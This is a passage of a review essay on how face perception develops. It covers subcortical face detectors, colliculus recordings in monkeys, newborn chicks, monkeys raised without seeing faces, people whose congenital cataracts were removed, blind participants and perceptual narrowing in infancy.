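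1. CONSPEC, a crude detector below the cortex, turns the infant's eyes towards anything with roughly the layout of a face.
2. Most such things are real faces, so the infant looks at faces more often than it otherwise would.
3. CONLERN, a learning system in the cortex with no initial preference for faces, receives all this input and gradually specializes in faces.

CONSPEC acts as a bias mainly by affecting which data the cortex learns from, because it gives the cortex no description of a face. As an invented example, suppose one in twenty things in an infant's view is a face, and the detector responds to 80% of faces and 10% of everything else. If the infant looks only at what triggers the detector, about 30% of what it looks at will be faces, roughly six times the share it would get by looking at random. The detector can therefore be crude, since responding to an occasional checkerboard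 does little harm as long as faces become much more common in the input. CONLERN would still have to learn what stays the same about a face seen in profile or in poor light.

The usual candidate for the detector's location is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the eye and directs gaze. One reason is the experiment in which newborns looking through one eye preferred face-like patterns only in the outer half of the visual field. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) list that result as a sign of subcortical processing, assuming that the outer half of each eye's view has the stronger connection to the colliculus. This evidence is indirect. Recordings from single neurons are more direct, but they come from monkeys.

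### Face signals in the monkey midbrain

In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (2014), Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus, of which 216 responded to pictures. Three dark blobs on a bright oval, much like the pattern used with newborns, drew the fastest responses. Blurring the pictures did not affect the responses, so the coarse detail that a newborn can see would be enough to trigger them.

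In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, Le and colleagues (2020) tested whether neurons in the superior colliculus respond to the arrangement of facial features. They drew eyes, eyebrows and a mouth inside four outlines, including a star and a square. The features formed an upright face, an upside-down face or one of two random arrangements. They also showed each outline empty. Across 146 neurons in two adult monkeys, both upright and upside-down faces drew stronger and faster responses than the random arrangements. Neurons that respond to the centre of gaze were the most selective. Le and colleagues concluded that the colliculus contains a broadly tuned face template.

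The template doesn't match newborn behaviour very well. Newborns prefer upright patterns to upside-down ones and lose the preference when light and dark are reversed, whereas these neurons responded strongly to face patterns in either orientation and either contrast. The fit was a little better for the neurons serving central vision. Their combined activity distinguished upright from upside-down faces between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and they favoured faces over empty outlines more strongly when the contrast was normal. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) think in *Face detection mechanisms* that it may be premature to call such responses face-specific. The neurons could be responding to symmetry, which is lost when the features are placed randomly but kept when a face is turned upside down.

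In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) showed two macaques 150 photographs, thirty each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and human-made objects. They matched the five sets for contrast, size and spatial frequency. The 222 superior colliculus neurons they recorded began to respond after about 40 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds about half of them distinguished between categories, and almost all of those preferred faces. A classifier that read the neurons' activity could tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy by 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100 milliseconds. Face-selective areas of the temporal cortex typically begin to distinguish faces only after 80 to 100 milliseconds.

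These neurons did carry some information about orientation. The classifier distinguished upright from upside-down faces with 59% accuracy in the early part of the response and 67% in the later part, compared with 50% for guessing.

The colliculus also detects objects other than faces. Bogadhi and Hafed (2023), in *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, compared images from seven object categories with control images matched for brightness and spatial frequency, and every type of neuron they identified responded more strongly to the real objects. The colliculus may therefore have a general response to objects that favors faces. Some of its neurons are also sensitive to facial expression. In Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, a conference abstract, 10–15% of neurons changed their response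 with expression at about 50 milliseconds, and the majority of these responded most strongly to threat or fear.

These experiments recorded neurons only in monkeys that had been looking at faces for years. Because the colliculus receives signals from the cortex, its preference for faces could be learned.

### The signal comes through the cortex

The two-process theory needs a detector that works while the cortex is still immature. The colliculus seemed well suited because some nerve fibres run to it directly from the eye. Signals also reach it by a longer route, through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station deep in the brain, and then the primary visual cortex (V1).

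Yu and colleagues tested which route carries the face signal by injecting a drug that temporarily silences part of the LGN. The colliculus neurons almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind, although the researchers had expected the direct fibres to preserve the early face preference.

*Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input...*, a commentary on the experiment, objects that some people with damage to V1 can still respond to things they report not seeing, including faces (blindsight). It also raises the possibility that silencing one side of the visual system lets the colliculus on the other side suppress the one on the silenced side. This inhibition would hide the effect of the direct fibres even though they still worked.

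Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, tested the suppression idea by silencing the opposite colliculus as well. The visual responses did not return. Silencing the LGN cut the average visual response of 115 neurons by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes a second, but neurons that fire when the eyes move still did so, so the colliculus had not simply shut down. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct fibres best, were no more effective than still ones. Silencing V1 also reduced the responses, by 95% in a session where the picture fell entirely within the silenced part of the visual field.

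This is strong evidence that the colliculus depends on V1 in adult monkeys with intact brains. The implications for newborns are less clear, and there are at least two ways to defend the theory.

V1 may already be developed enough at birth to support face detection. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of V1 whose units each respond to an edge of a particular size, position and direction. A classifier that combined these units' outputs separated faces from other categories with about 80% accuracy, similar to the early response of the colliculus. The detector would therefore need only edges, not face-selective cortex. Infant monkeys seem to have some of the necessary neurons. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) cites recordings that found V1 neurons tuned to the direction of edges as early as one week of age. In the paper's own brain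 scans, however, V1 responded only weakly before four weeks, while the LGN responded strongly at ten days.

The other possibility is that the direct fibres do more in newborns than in adults. Katz and colleagues suggest that these fibres might mainly help organize the colliculus's map of the visual field during development. They also note that the colliculus responds to visual stimuli in monkeys with long-standing V1 damage, so pathways that look silent when V1 is suddenly shut down may gain strength over weeks or months. But that is recovery from injury in a mature brain, and nobody knows whether a newborn's brain works similarly.

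Recordings from newborn monkeys could decide between these possibilities. The neuroscientist Vlad Ayzenberg says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same finding in newborns would settle the developmental debate. Krauzlis, who led the original recordings, said in an NIH announcement that he believes the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition.

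If the signal does pass through V1 in newborns, calling the detector subcortical would be misleading. But the theory could still be right that a crude mechanism turns the eyes toward faces and so supplies them to a learner in the temporal cortex, even if both receive their input from V1.

### Chicks that have never seen a face

Researchers can control what a chick sees from the moment it hatches, which they can't fully do with a human newborn. Chicks also walk and feed themselves within about a day, so they can show a preference by approaching something.

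Rosa Salva and colleagues hatched 40 chicks in darkness, housed them singly in cages lined with white paper, and covered each chick's head or eyes during handling. On its second day, each chick went into the middle of a 45-centimetre runway with a colour photograph of a human face at one end and a scrambled version, with the same colours and spatial frequencies, at the other. Twenty-nine chicks approached the face first and eleven the scrambled image. Of the time the chicks spent near either picture, an average of 71% was near the face. Thirteen human newborns, one to five days old, shown the same kinds of picture, spent 78% of their looking time on the face.

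A scrambled image is a weak control because it has no head, no symmetry and no distinct parts. Other experiments control for some of these differences. *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks* (Rosa Salva and Vallortigara, 2010) reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen the arrangement of features inside a face preferred face-like drawings no matter how many elements were in the upper half, and that the eye region was crucial. Top-heaviness, the strongest rival explanation for human newborns' preference for faces, therefore doesn't explain the chicks' preference.

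The chicks' preference extends to other species. In a 1988 experiment by Johnson and Horn, chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a red box, but were just as willing to approach a stuffed duck or polecat. The hen's head alone was as attractive as the whole bird. The bias is built in, but it sometimes seems to need a trigger. In another experiment, it emerged two to five hours after general stimulation, such as being able to move around, being handled or hearing a hen's calls.

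In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that might support the preference. They kept six chicks in individual cages with non-reflective walls, and the chicks' caretakers wore featureless black masks. Between the eighth and twelfth days after hatching, the researchers recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, an area that handles several kinds of complex information. Each chick watched dots appear for half a second inside the outline of a head, forming an upright face, the same face upside down, a line, a pair of eyes, a single eye or a beak.

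A neuron counted as face-selective if its response to the upright face differed significantly from its response to each of the other patterns for at least a tenth of a second. Forty-three neurons, or 8%, met this standard, and 32 of them responded to the upright face either at least twice as strongly as to the others or at most half as strongly. The upside-down face and the line contain the same three dots as the upright face and have nearly the same brightness and spatial frequencies, so those properties can't explain the difference. When the researchers shifted the eyes to one side, the responses to the face weakened.

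The evidence is less clear-cut than those figures suggest. When the researchers shuffled the trial labels, about 20 neurons passed the test by chance, so nearly half of the 43 could be false positives. Another 39 neurons were selective for the beak alone. The population as a whole gives better evidence. A classifier that used only the face-selective neurons identified the upright face 42% of the time, against 9% for guessing among eleven patterns. Some of that success was inevitable because the researchers had picked those neurons for favouring the upright face, but a classifier that used all the recorded neurons still reached 24%.

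These neurons may not be the detector itself. About a third of them began responding selectively only after the pattern had vanished, which suggests a later stage of processing. Much of the area's visual input comes through the optic tectum, the bird counterpart of the superior colliculus. Kobylkov and colleagues think detection could happen at that earlier stage, but acknowledge that showing this would require recordings from the tectum of young animals that have never seen a face.

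The chick experiments show that a vertebrate brain can prefer face-like patterns without having seen a face. They are weaker evidence about which structure is responsible in humans. Katz and colleagues report that only 5–10% of the cells that carry signals out of a primate's eye project directly to the colliculus, whereas in most vertebrates that is the main route. A detector that works well in a chick's tectum might get too little input to work in the same place in a human infant.

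### When the cortex becomes selective for faces

Adult monkeys have several face patches, regions in the lower temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other things. Livingstone and colleagues followed their development by scanning four infant macaques, two of them repeatedly from ten days to more than two years of age. The monkeys lived with their mothers in a room with other monkeys and saw plenty of faces. The researchers scanned them awake, using an injected contrast agent to measure blood volume.

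A stable set of face patches appeared between 153 and 277 days of age, depending on the monkey. From then on, each animal kept its own pattern, including small differences between the two halves of its brain. At 73 to 102 days, the areas that would become patches responded strongly to faces, but just as strongly to objects. They became selective mainly because their response to objects declined. This fits a learning system that starts without a specialty.

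Month-old monkeys would not look at still pictures, so Livingstone and colleagues showed them films. The regions that would become face patches responded more to films of monkeys grooming one another than to films of traffic or landscapes, but they responded about as much to the grooming films with the faces pixelated. In older animals, visible faces drew a clearly stronger response than pixelated ones. The researchers concluded that the temporal cortex has a rough organization from early on, probably innate, which experience refines into face patches.

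They also looked for signs that face responses start in deeper structures. Neither the pulvinar nor the amygdala, which come after the colliculus on the proposed subcortical route, responded more to faces than to other images at any age. This is evidence against the idea that those structures send the cortex a face signal to learn from. The result is still compatible with a mechanism that works by moving the eyes, because the cortex would then learn from ordinary visual input.

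Human infants seem to develop face-selective responses earlier than monkeys do. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite an fMRI study that found these responses in several cortical regions in infants two to nine months old. They also note that in Marco Buiatti's EEG study of infants one to four days old, part of the response to face-like patterns apparently came from the cortex. Vallortigara, who worked on that study, adds in The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* that the response weakened over the first hours and days, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the infants were learning it. The gap between humans and monkeys is larger than it looks, because vision researchers often treat a week of a macaque's development as roughly equal to a month of a human's.

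Researchers disagree about what the early responses mean. Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone argue that the newborn cortex contains a map of the visual field and little else. Infants look straight at faces, and faces are rounded, so faces keep activating the part of the map that serves central vision and prefers curved shapes. That part then becomes the face region. The adult cortex also has regions for buildings and written text, which are too recent for evolution to have produced regions for them, so experience must be able to create them.

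Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that brain scans may miss face-selective neurons that are few and scattered. Monkeys as young as 39 days have face-selective neurons, although these fire less than in adults. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also ask why the central part of the map should prefer exactly these shapes unless evolution had fitted it to something as important as faces. They think the newborn EEG signal might only be the cortex passing on a response that began in deeper structures.

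The human infants in the fMRI and EEG studies had already seen faces, so those results can't settle this. Monkeys raised without seeing faces provide a more direct test. They did not develop normal face patches, though long deprivation may itself damage the cortex.

### How a detector could form without seeing faces

Genes could specify the wiring directly. Zebrafish larvae, for example, have a dedicated pathway for recognizing small moving prey, as Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out. A face is a more complicated pattern, but the V1 model suggests that a detector may need little more than suitable connection strengths between edge-sensitive neurons and the colliculus. The model learned those strengths from labelled photographs, so in a newborn, evolution or some other kind of experience would have to supply them. Units that prefer faces can appear in artificial networks even before training,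 so evolution may not have to specify all of the wiring.

A newborn could also have learned to detect faces before birth. In 2003 the computer scientists James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen published a model in which the fetal brain generates its own training data, through waves of spontaneous activity that travel from the brainstem to the visual areas during REM sleep. They simulated two visual areas that learn by strengthening connections between units that are active together. The lower area, corresponding to V1, learned from random blurred discs and became sensitive to edges. The higher area learned from groups of three dots, arranged like two eyes and a mouth. After this prenatal training, the model responded more strongly to many of the drawings and photographs that newborns prefer. When it then learned from images of real faces, its response to schematic drawings declined, much as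 it does in infants.

The model challenges the two-process theory because a single learning system produces both the newborn preference and the later skill. Its weakness is that nobody has shown that spontaneous activity in a fetus takes the form of three dots. If it does, genes must still specify the pattern, so the model moves the prior from the connections to the generator of the training data. This could be efficient, since a simple generator may take fewer instructions to specify than a network of connections, and the brain could use the same learning rule before and after birth.

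Alexandre Pitti and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the training data come from touch. The deeper layers of the colliculus contain a map of the body surface, and the upper layers contain a map of the visual field. In their simulation, a fetus's facial movements produce touch signals. A middle layer receives input from both maps, and the same kind of learning rule aligns the two. After learning, this layer was sensitive to the arrangement of eyes and mouth in a visual pattern, although the simulated fetus had never seen a face. On this account, genes only have to provide two maps with roughly the same orientation, and the rest is learned from the infant's own face.

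Touch could teach a fetus where eyes and mouths are, but not that they are darker than the surrounding skin. The model therefore doesn't by itself explain why newborns lose interest in a face with reversed contrast. Timing may be a problem too. Pitti and colleagues had in mind the last third of pregnancy, when fetuses begin to control their eye and face movements. If the preference for face-like lights that Ronga and colleagues reported at 26 weeks is real, learning from touch would have to start earlier.

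## What happens to face perception when early experience is missing?

According to the two-process theory, a newborn's face detector only directs the eyes towards face-like patterns, and the cortex learns about faces from what the infant then sees. An infant raised without seeing faces should therefore still look towards a face-like pattern, but no part of its cortex should specialise in faces. Two laboratories have raised monkeys this way, and their results on where the monkeys look seem to conflict.

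### Monkeys raised without faces

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant Japanese macaques from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. Sugita then showed them pairs of photographs before they had seen a real face, and they looked more at both human and monkey faces than at objects. In a habituation test, which is also an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignment 5* (2019), the monkeys could tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey.

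Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards the animals could tell apart faces of the species they had seen, but had marked difficulty regaining this ability for the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys have some ability with faces that doesn't depend on experience, and that the first faces they see turn a broad prototype into a specific one.

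For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. They played with the infants several times a day, changed the toys often and hung up fur-covered surrogate mothers that moved when the animals did. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room but let their sounds and smells through. The infants saw faces only in pictures during tests, which took at most two hours a week and mostly used pictures of other things. Four normally raised monkeys served as controls.

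The control monkeys had four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain, and the patches stayed in the same places from one scan to the next. In the deprived monkeys, the patches were weak, shifting or absent. Arcaro and colleagues measured this consistency by correlating the maps from different sessions, leaving out spots that responded more to objects than to faces. The average correlation was 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so what little face preference the deprived monkeys had did not recur in the same spots.

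Other parts of their visual cortex seemed normal. Patches for bodies and scenes formed in roughly the usual places, and the map of the visual field closely resembled the controls'. The hand patches were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the controls. They were centred where hand patches normally lie, deeper in the groove than face patches, so hands had probably not taken over the region where face patches usually form. That region still responded to faces in the deprived monkeys, but less than to hands or objects.

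Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in 266 pictures, 19 of which showed both faces and hands prominently. In those 19, all four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The controls preferred faces well before they had face patches. The deprived monkeys, who first saw such pictures after 90 days of age, never preferred faces. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that infants learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives, and that this looking produces the face patches.

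### Why the monkeys looked at different things

Arcaro and colleagues reexamined Sugita's statistics. On average, the deprived monkeys looked at faces more often than at objects, but the difference was statistically significant only in the control animals. The same pattern held for telling faces apart. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't support an inborn bias.

That goes too far, because a non-significant difference in a small group is weak evidence that there is no difference, and significance in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The criticism does mean that the preference Sugita reported is much less certain than the summary of the paper suggests.

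The two studies also gave the monkeys different choices. Sugita offered a face or an object. Arcaro and colleagues analysed pictures that showed both faces and hands, and these animals had associated hands with food and play since birth. Monkeys with a weak built-in interest in faces could prefer faces to objects and still prefer hands to faces. The experiments also used different species, although there is some evidence for an early bias in rhesus macaques too. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, cites work on three-week-old rhesus infants raised without faces. This work supports a coarse early representation of faces, which exposure quickly narrows to the animals' own species.

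With only seven monkeys, chance is a concern. If rearing had no effect on looking, the probability that the three deprived monkeys would be the three that looked least at faces is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Even complete separation between groups of three and four can't give stronger evidence than that, however many sessions each animal completes. Arcaro and colleagues describe their sample as too small for robust comparisons between groups and rely mainly on tests within each monkey.

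### Can both results be right?

These findings are compatible if detecting faces and building face regions in the cortex are separate processes. Kobylkov and Vallortigara defend this reading, arguing that a scan of the cortex can't rule out a face detector in deeper structures. They also use one of the findings to support their view. If normally raised monkeys look at faces before they have face patches, something other than the patches must be directing their gaze.

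The two sides agree more than their papers suggest. In a letter, Livingstone (2018) supports the view that subcortical processes drive early looking at faces until cortical mechanisms take over, but rejects "the idea of an actual face template". The remaining dispute is largely about how specific the early bias is, and looking times in human newborns have not settled that question either.

Timing also complicates this reading. Human newborns' tendency to follow faces fades at about a month. Macaques develop roughly four times as fast, so their equivalent would end within the first few weeks. Arcaro and colleagues first tested the deprived animals after 90 days, which would have been too late to detect it. But then Sugita's monkeys should not have shown it at six months or later. Perhaps the early bias lasts longer in animals that have had no faces to learn from, or perhaps Sugita measured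 a different preference. Neither experiment distinguishes between these possibilities.

The separate-processes explanation could also be adjusted to fit any result. Arcaro and colleagues point out that an inborn interest in faces that disappears without exposure to faces is very hard to distinguish from a learned one. The explanation is useful only if some finding would count against it, and at least two might. First, researchers could show face-like patterns and matched controls to newborn monkeys that have never seen a face. If these monkeys had no preference in their first days while normally raised newborns did, detection itself would depend on seeing faces. Second, researchers could record from single neurons in the cortex of older deprived monkeys before any exposure to faces. If face-selective neurons were already there in their usual clusters, cortical specialisation would not require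 seeing faces.

### Meeting faces late

Arcaro and colleagues later moved their monkeys into ordinary social groups, where they fitted in normally. This let the laboratory test whether years of seeing faces could reverse the effects of deprivation. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three deprived monkeys two, three and five years, respectively, after their first exposure to faces, along with three controls. The two with less experience still looked more at hands than at faces, but the one with five years of experience no longer did.

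Their neurons had changed less. In all three, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, where face patches normally form, responded to a mixture of faces and hands. Sharma and Livingstone also showed pictures of 18 monkeys, each with a threatening and a neutral expression. In the controls, they could identify the pictured individual from the neurons' activity regardless of its expression, and the expression regardless of the individual. They could identify neither from the neurons of any deprived monkey.

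A related abstract by Sharma and colleagues emphasizes recovery, describing monkeys that learned to look at faces and developed face-selective neurons after late exposure, though with the same mixing of faces and hands and with poor tuning for identity, expression and viewpoint. The higher visual cortex therefore remains able to learn about faces for years, but the monkeys did not recover the ability to recognize an individual across changes of expression or viewpoint, which is a form of robust generalization. Sugita's monkeys told faces apart after a single month, but this doesn't show that they had that ability, because an animal can distinguish two photographs by one visible detail without being able to recognize a face when its expression changes.

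A sensitive period is a limited time in development when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. Poor recovery after late exposure is what we would expect if face perception had such a period, but it doesn't prove that one exists. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) offers a second explanation. The deprived monkeys spent their first year becoming experts on hands, and that learning may interfere with face perception regardless of age.

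Better evidence for a sensitive period comes from giving the same experience at different ages. Livingstone's laboratory trained monkeys to tell apart human symbols, which monkeys don't encounter in nature. Intensive training early in life produced brain regions selective for the symbols, always in similar places, and the same training in adults did not. The monkeys trained young also became more fluent than those trained as adults. Monkeys have no inborn detector for these symbols, so a sensitive period doesn't require one.

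Sugita's findings in monkeys do not fit easily with a sensitive period that closes at a fixed age. Some of the monkeys had seen no faces for two years, yet a month of exposure to faces still had a strong, selective effect. The period may instead start when an animal first sees faces, whatever its age.

### Cataracts removed in infancy

Researchers cannot ethically deprive infants of faces, but some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Until surgeons remove the clouded lenses, these infants can tell light from dark but see no patterns. Years later, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested how well such people could tell faces apart, using two sets of "sisters" made by altering one woman's photograph. In one set, the faces had different eyes and mouths. In the other, they had the same features spaced slightly closer together or farther apart. The former cataract patients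 performed normally on the first set but poorly on the second.

The former cataract patients also lacked the usual tendency to see a face as a whole. When the top half of one face is joined to the bottom half of another, most people see a single face, so identical top halves look different if the bottom halves differ. The patients did not experience this illusion. *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes various studies finding that such people can still detect faces, distinguish them from other things, tell individuals apart by the shape of the eyes, mouth or outline, and read expressions. Some studies found them worse at remembering faces and at automatically following another person's gaze.

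The lost skills are ones that young babies don't have yet. A normally sighted two-month-old can't use small differences in spacing either, and the ability takes years to mature. Maurer calls this a "sleeper effect", in which missing input in the first months prevents the normal development of a skill that would only have appeared later. Early vision apparently prepares the brain to learn about faces later.

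Le Grand's group then asked which half of the brain needs the input. In young infants, each eye sends signals mainly to the opposite hemisphere, and the hemispheres share little visual information, so a cataract in only the left eye mostly deprives the right hemisphere. People treated for left-eye cataracts later judged the spacing of facial features poorly, while those treated for right-eye cataracts performed normally. In the left-eye group, the left hemisphere had received patterned input but still could not take over. This is good evidence that the right hemisphere has a special readiness for this skill from the start, but needs early input to develop it. The result fits the experience-expectant view better than the idea of a general learner that could specialise anywhere.

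Mattioni and colleagues looked for lasting effects in the brain by scanning 15 adults who had been born with cataracts, 14 of whom were included in the analysis, while they viewed faces, bodies, houses, tools and words. Their primary visual cortex encoded the simple visual properties of the pictures less well than that of 16 controls. But the ventral occipito-temporal cortex, which is later in the visual pathway and contains the human face regions, separated the five categories as well as it did in the controls. A neural network trained on altered images showed the same pattern.

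Mattioni and colleagues tested whether the cataract group's present eyesight explained the result by showing normally sighted people pictures blurred to match the group's average and worst acuity. The blur reduced the separation of categories in these viewers. The cataract group, who always see less sharply, seem to have learned to cope with blurred vision.

This only partly answers the behavioural studies. A brain region can distinguish faces from houses without registering the distance between two eyes, so normal category coding is compatible with the deficit Le Grand and Maurer found. The deprivation was also short, lasting between 3 and 143 days, and four of the 14 people could see patterns within three weeks of birth. The scans show that a face region can form despite a couple of months without patterned vision, but they can't show the effect of a much longer gap.

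### Sight restored years late

Children go without sight for longer where families have little access to eye surgery. Project Prakash, which Pawan Sinha of MIT founded, treats children in India born with curable blindness and studies how their vision develops. In 2017 Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues reported on five people who had gained sight late in childhood. Immediately after surgery, the five could not tell faces from non-faces in pictures that resembled faces to varying degrees, but they improved markedly over the following months.

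If people had a built-in face detector that survived years of darkness and worked with any reasonable input, the children should have picked out faces at once. They did not, although their eyesight soon after surgery was sharper than a newborn's. The detector may need use to survive, or it may steer the eyes without letting anyone judge whether something is a face. In either case, late learners could acquire the category "face" without much help from it.

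Finer skills recover less well. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence that children who gain sight late have trouble recognizing faces and judging how facial features are arranged. Their vision starts out much clearer than a newborn's, so they skip the blurry early months that some researchers think help learning.

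Brain measurements are consistent with this. Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025) showed people six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face. A brain that distinguishes faces from other objects produces an EEG signal at the rate the faces appear, 1.2 times a second. People whose congenital cataracts had been removed produced this signal, but it was smaller and later than normal. Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, found that such people had markedly reduced selectivity for faces, while their selectivity for scenes was indistinguishable from that of controls.

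Poor eyesight alone would probably not produce that pattern. When Mattioni and colleagues blurred pictures for normally sighted viewers, activity fell most clearly for houses, in the regions that handle places. Blurred vision alone should therefore cause more trouble with scenes than with faces, but Rączy's participants had more trouble with faces. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and measures.

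The difference between Mattioni's normal face responses and Rączy's weak ones probably has to do with how long the participants were blind. Rączy's study came from an Indo-German collaboration (Padikkal, 2025, *Sight and Sound*). *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans*, another study with members of this collaboration, included ten people with congenital cataracts recruited at the same eye institute in Hyderabad. Only two had surgery in their first year, and the others had it after the age of six. The term "congenital cataract" therefore covers both months and years without patterned vision, which may have quite different effects.

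### More than faces is missing

A cataract blocks all patterned vision, and its effects continue after the lens is removed. *Global processing in amblyopia* (Hamm, Black and colleagues, 2014) reviews amblyopia, a lasting weakness of vision that follows abnormal visual input in childhood, including from cataracts. People whose amblyopia comes from cataracts often have reduced visual sharpness and contrast sensitivity, and few of those born with cataracts can judge depth by comparing the two eyes' images. Any of these losses might make it harder to judge the distance between the eyes in a photograph of a face.

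Ming, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Psychophysical assessment of face perception deficits in adults with amblyopia*, tested 25 patients, almost all of whom had amblyopia caused by a squint or by unequal focus between the eyes. These patients had seen faces all their lives, mostly through one good eye. When detecting faces in visual noise through the weak eye, they needed a clearer image than healthy people did. Weak early vision can therefore impair face detection even when people see plenty of faces.

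The losses extend beyond faces. Researchers presenting to the Vision Sciences Society in 2026 reported that early-onset blindness causes lasting impairments in Gestalt grouping, the ability to see separate elements as one form. If people who gain sight late have trouble assembling any pattern into a whole, their trouble with whole faces doesn't require a face-specific explanation. The brain also reorganises during blindness. Collignon, Dormal and colleagues (2015) found that after a brief period of blindness in infancy, parts of the visual cortex continued to respond to sound into later life. Rączy and colleagues found signs that such responses may help people who gain sight to acquire visual categories, so the reorganisation may not be purely a handicap.

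Monkeys raised by masked caretakers avoid most of these problems because they see normally, so comparing them with cataract patients might separate the effect of missing faces from the effect of missing vision. Sharma's recordings count against the view, suggested by Sugita's experiment, that any patterned vision is enough to prepare the brain and that faces can come later. One monkey still lacked proper tuning for identity after years of normal sight and five years of company. Results from artificial networks give some support to the older view. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found face-selective units, though less specialised ones, in a network trained without faces.

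Masks deprive infant monkeys of face-to-face social exchange as well as the sight of faces. A mother monkey gazes at her newborn and exchanges expressions with it, and Dettmer, Kaburu and colleagues (2016), in *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys*, linked such contact to how sociable infants later became. Some of the deprived monkeys' indifference to faces might therefore reflect the lack of this exchange more than the lack of visual exposure. Raising infants with many videos of faces but no face-to-face contact would help separate the two explanations.

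### Face regions in people who have never seen

Congenitally blind people are the opposite case, because they have long experience of other people but have never seen a face. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a 2026 review, collects experiments in which blind participants listened to sounds related to faces, tools or scenes. Their patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex closely resembled those of sighted people. Touch can also produce face-selective responses. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues had congenitally blind people feel 3D-printed faces and other objects inside a scanner, and found such responses in the lateral fusiform gyrus, where the main face region is in sighted people.

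*Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023) used a device that converts images into sound. In all the early-blind participants, the left fusiform face area responded more strongly to schematic faces than to houses. The researchers left open whether experience of face-like geometry through any sense is enough for the region to develop, or whether evolution specified part of its computation in advance.

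These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that looking creates the face region. Arcaro and Livingstone report that people blind from birth still have the map of the visual field, which is the scaffold in their theory. But people who can't see don't bring faces into central vision, which is the step in the theory that assigns faces to one part of the map. Ratan Murty and colleagues propose that long-range connections decide the location instead. On this account, one patch of cortex is connected from early on to the areas that deal with people and social signals, and it comes to handle faces because of those connections. Sight is normally the main source of information about faces, but the patch will work with touch or sound if it receives those instead.

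This bias is a constraint on architecture. It determines which part of the brain will learn about faces and which signals that part can combine, but it contains no description of a face. The results from the blind participants can't show whether anything more is innate, because the participants were adults who had touched their own faces and heard voices all their lives. The activity might also be feedback from other areas that recognized the object first.

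Connections may also explain why the deprived monkeys differ from blind humans. The monkeys could touch their own faces and hear and smell other monkeys, so the place for a face region may have existed in their brains too, but they lacked the experience needed to link it to the sight of a face. Arcaro and colleagues scanned the monkeys only while the animals looked at pictures. Scanning them while they felt a face with their hands would test the idea, since a region fixed by its connections should respond to touch even if it doesn't respond to pictures.

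## Why do infants lose the ability to tell some faces apart?

Unlike the monkeys raised by masked carers, most infants see faces every day, but nearly all of those faces are human, and most belong to one racial group. During their first year, infants lose sensitivity to differences within kinds of stimuli they rarely encounter, which is called perceptual narrowing. The adult counterpart is the other-race effect, in which people are worse at recognizing faces from racial groups they have seen little of. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 91 samples with nearly 5,000 participants. Compared with own-race faces, people correctly recognized fewer of the other-race faces they had seen before and wrongly claimed to recognize more of those they hadn't.

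The idea of narrowing came from research on speech. English-learning infants of six to eight months can tell apart two Hindi consonants that English-speaking adults confuse. Maurer and Werker (2014), in *Perceptual Narrowing During Infancy*, report that this ability declines between 6 and 10 months of age. The finding surprised researchers who had assumed that perception only improves with age.

### From monkey faces to human groups

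Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, looked for the same decline with faces. They showed photographs of people and macaques to six-month-olds, nine-month-olds and adults. Each participant saw one face, then the same face beside a new one of the same species. Looking longer at the new face counted as recognizing the old one. All three age groups could tell two people apart, but only the six-month-olds could tell two monkeys apart. Science News' *Baby Facial* adds that the same group had already found brain-wave signs of recognition in six-month-olds, but not in adults, when they saw familiar monkey faces from a new angle.

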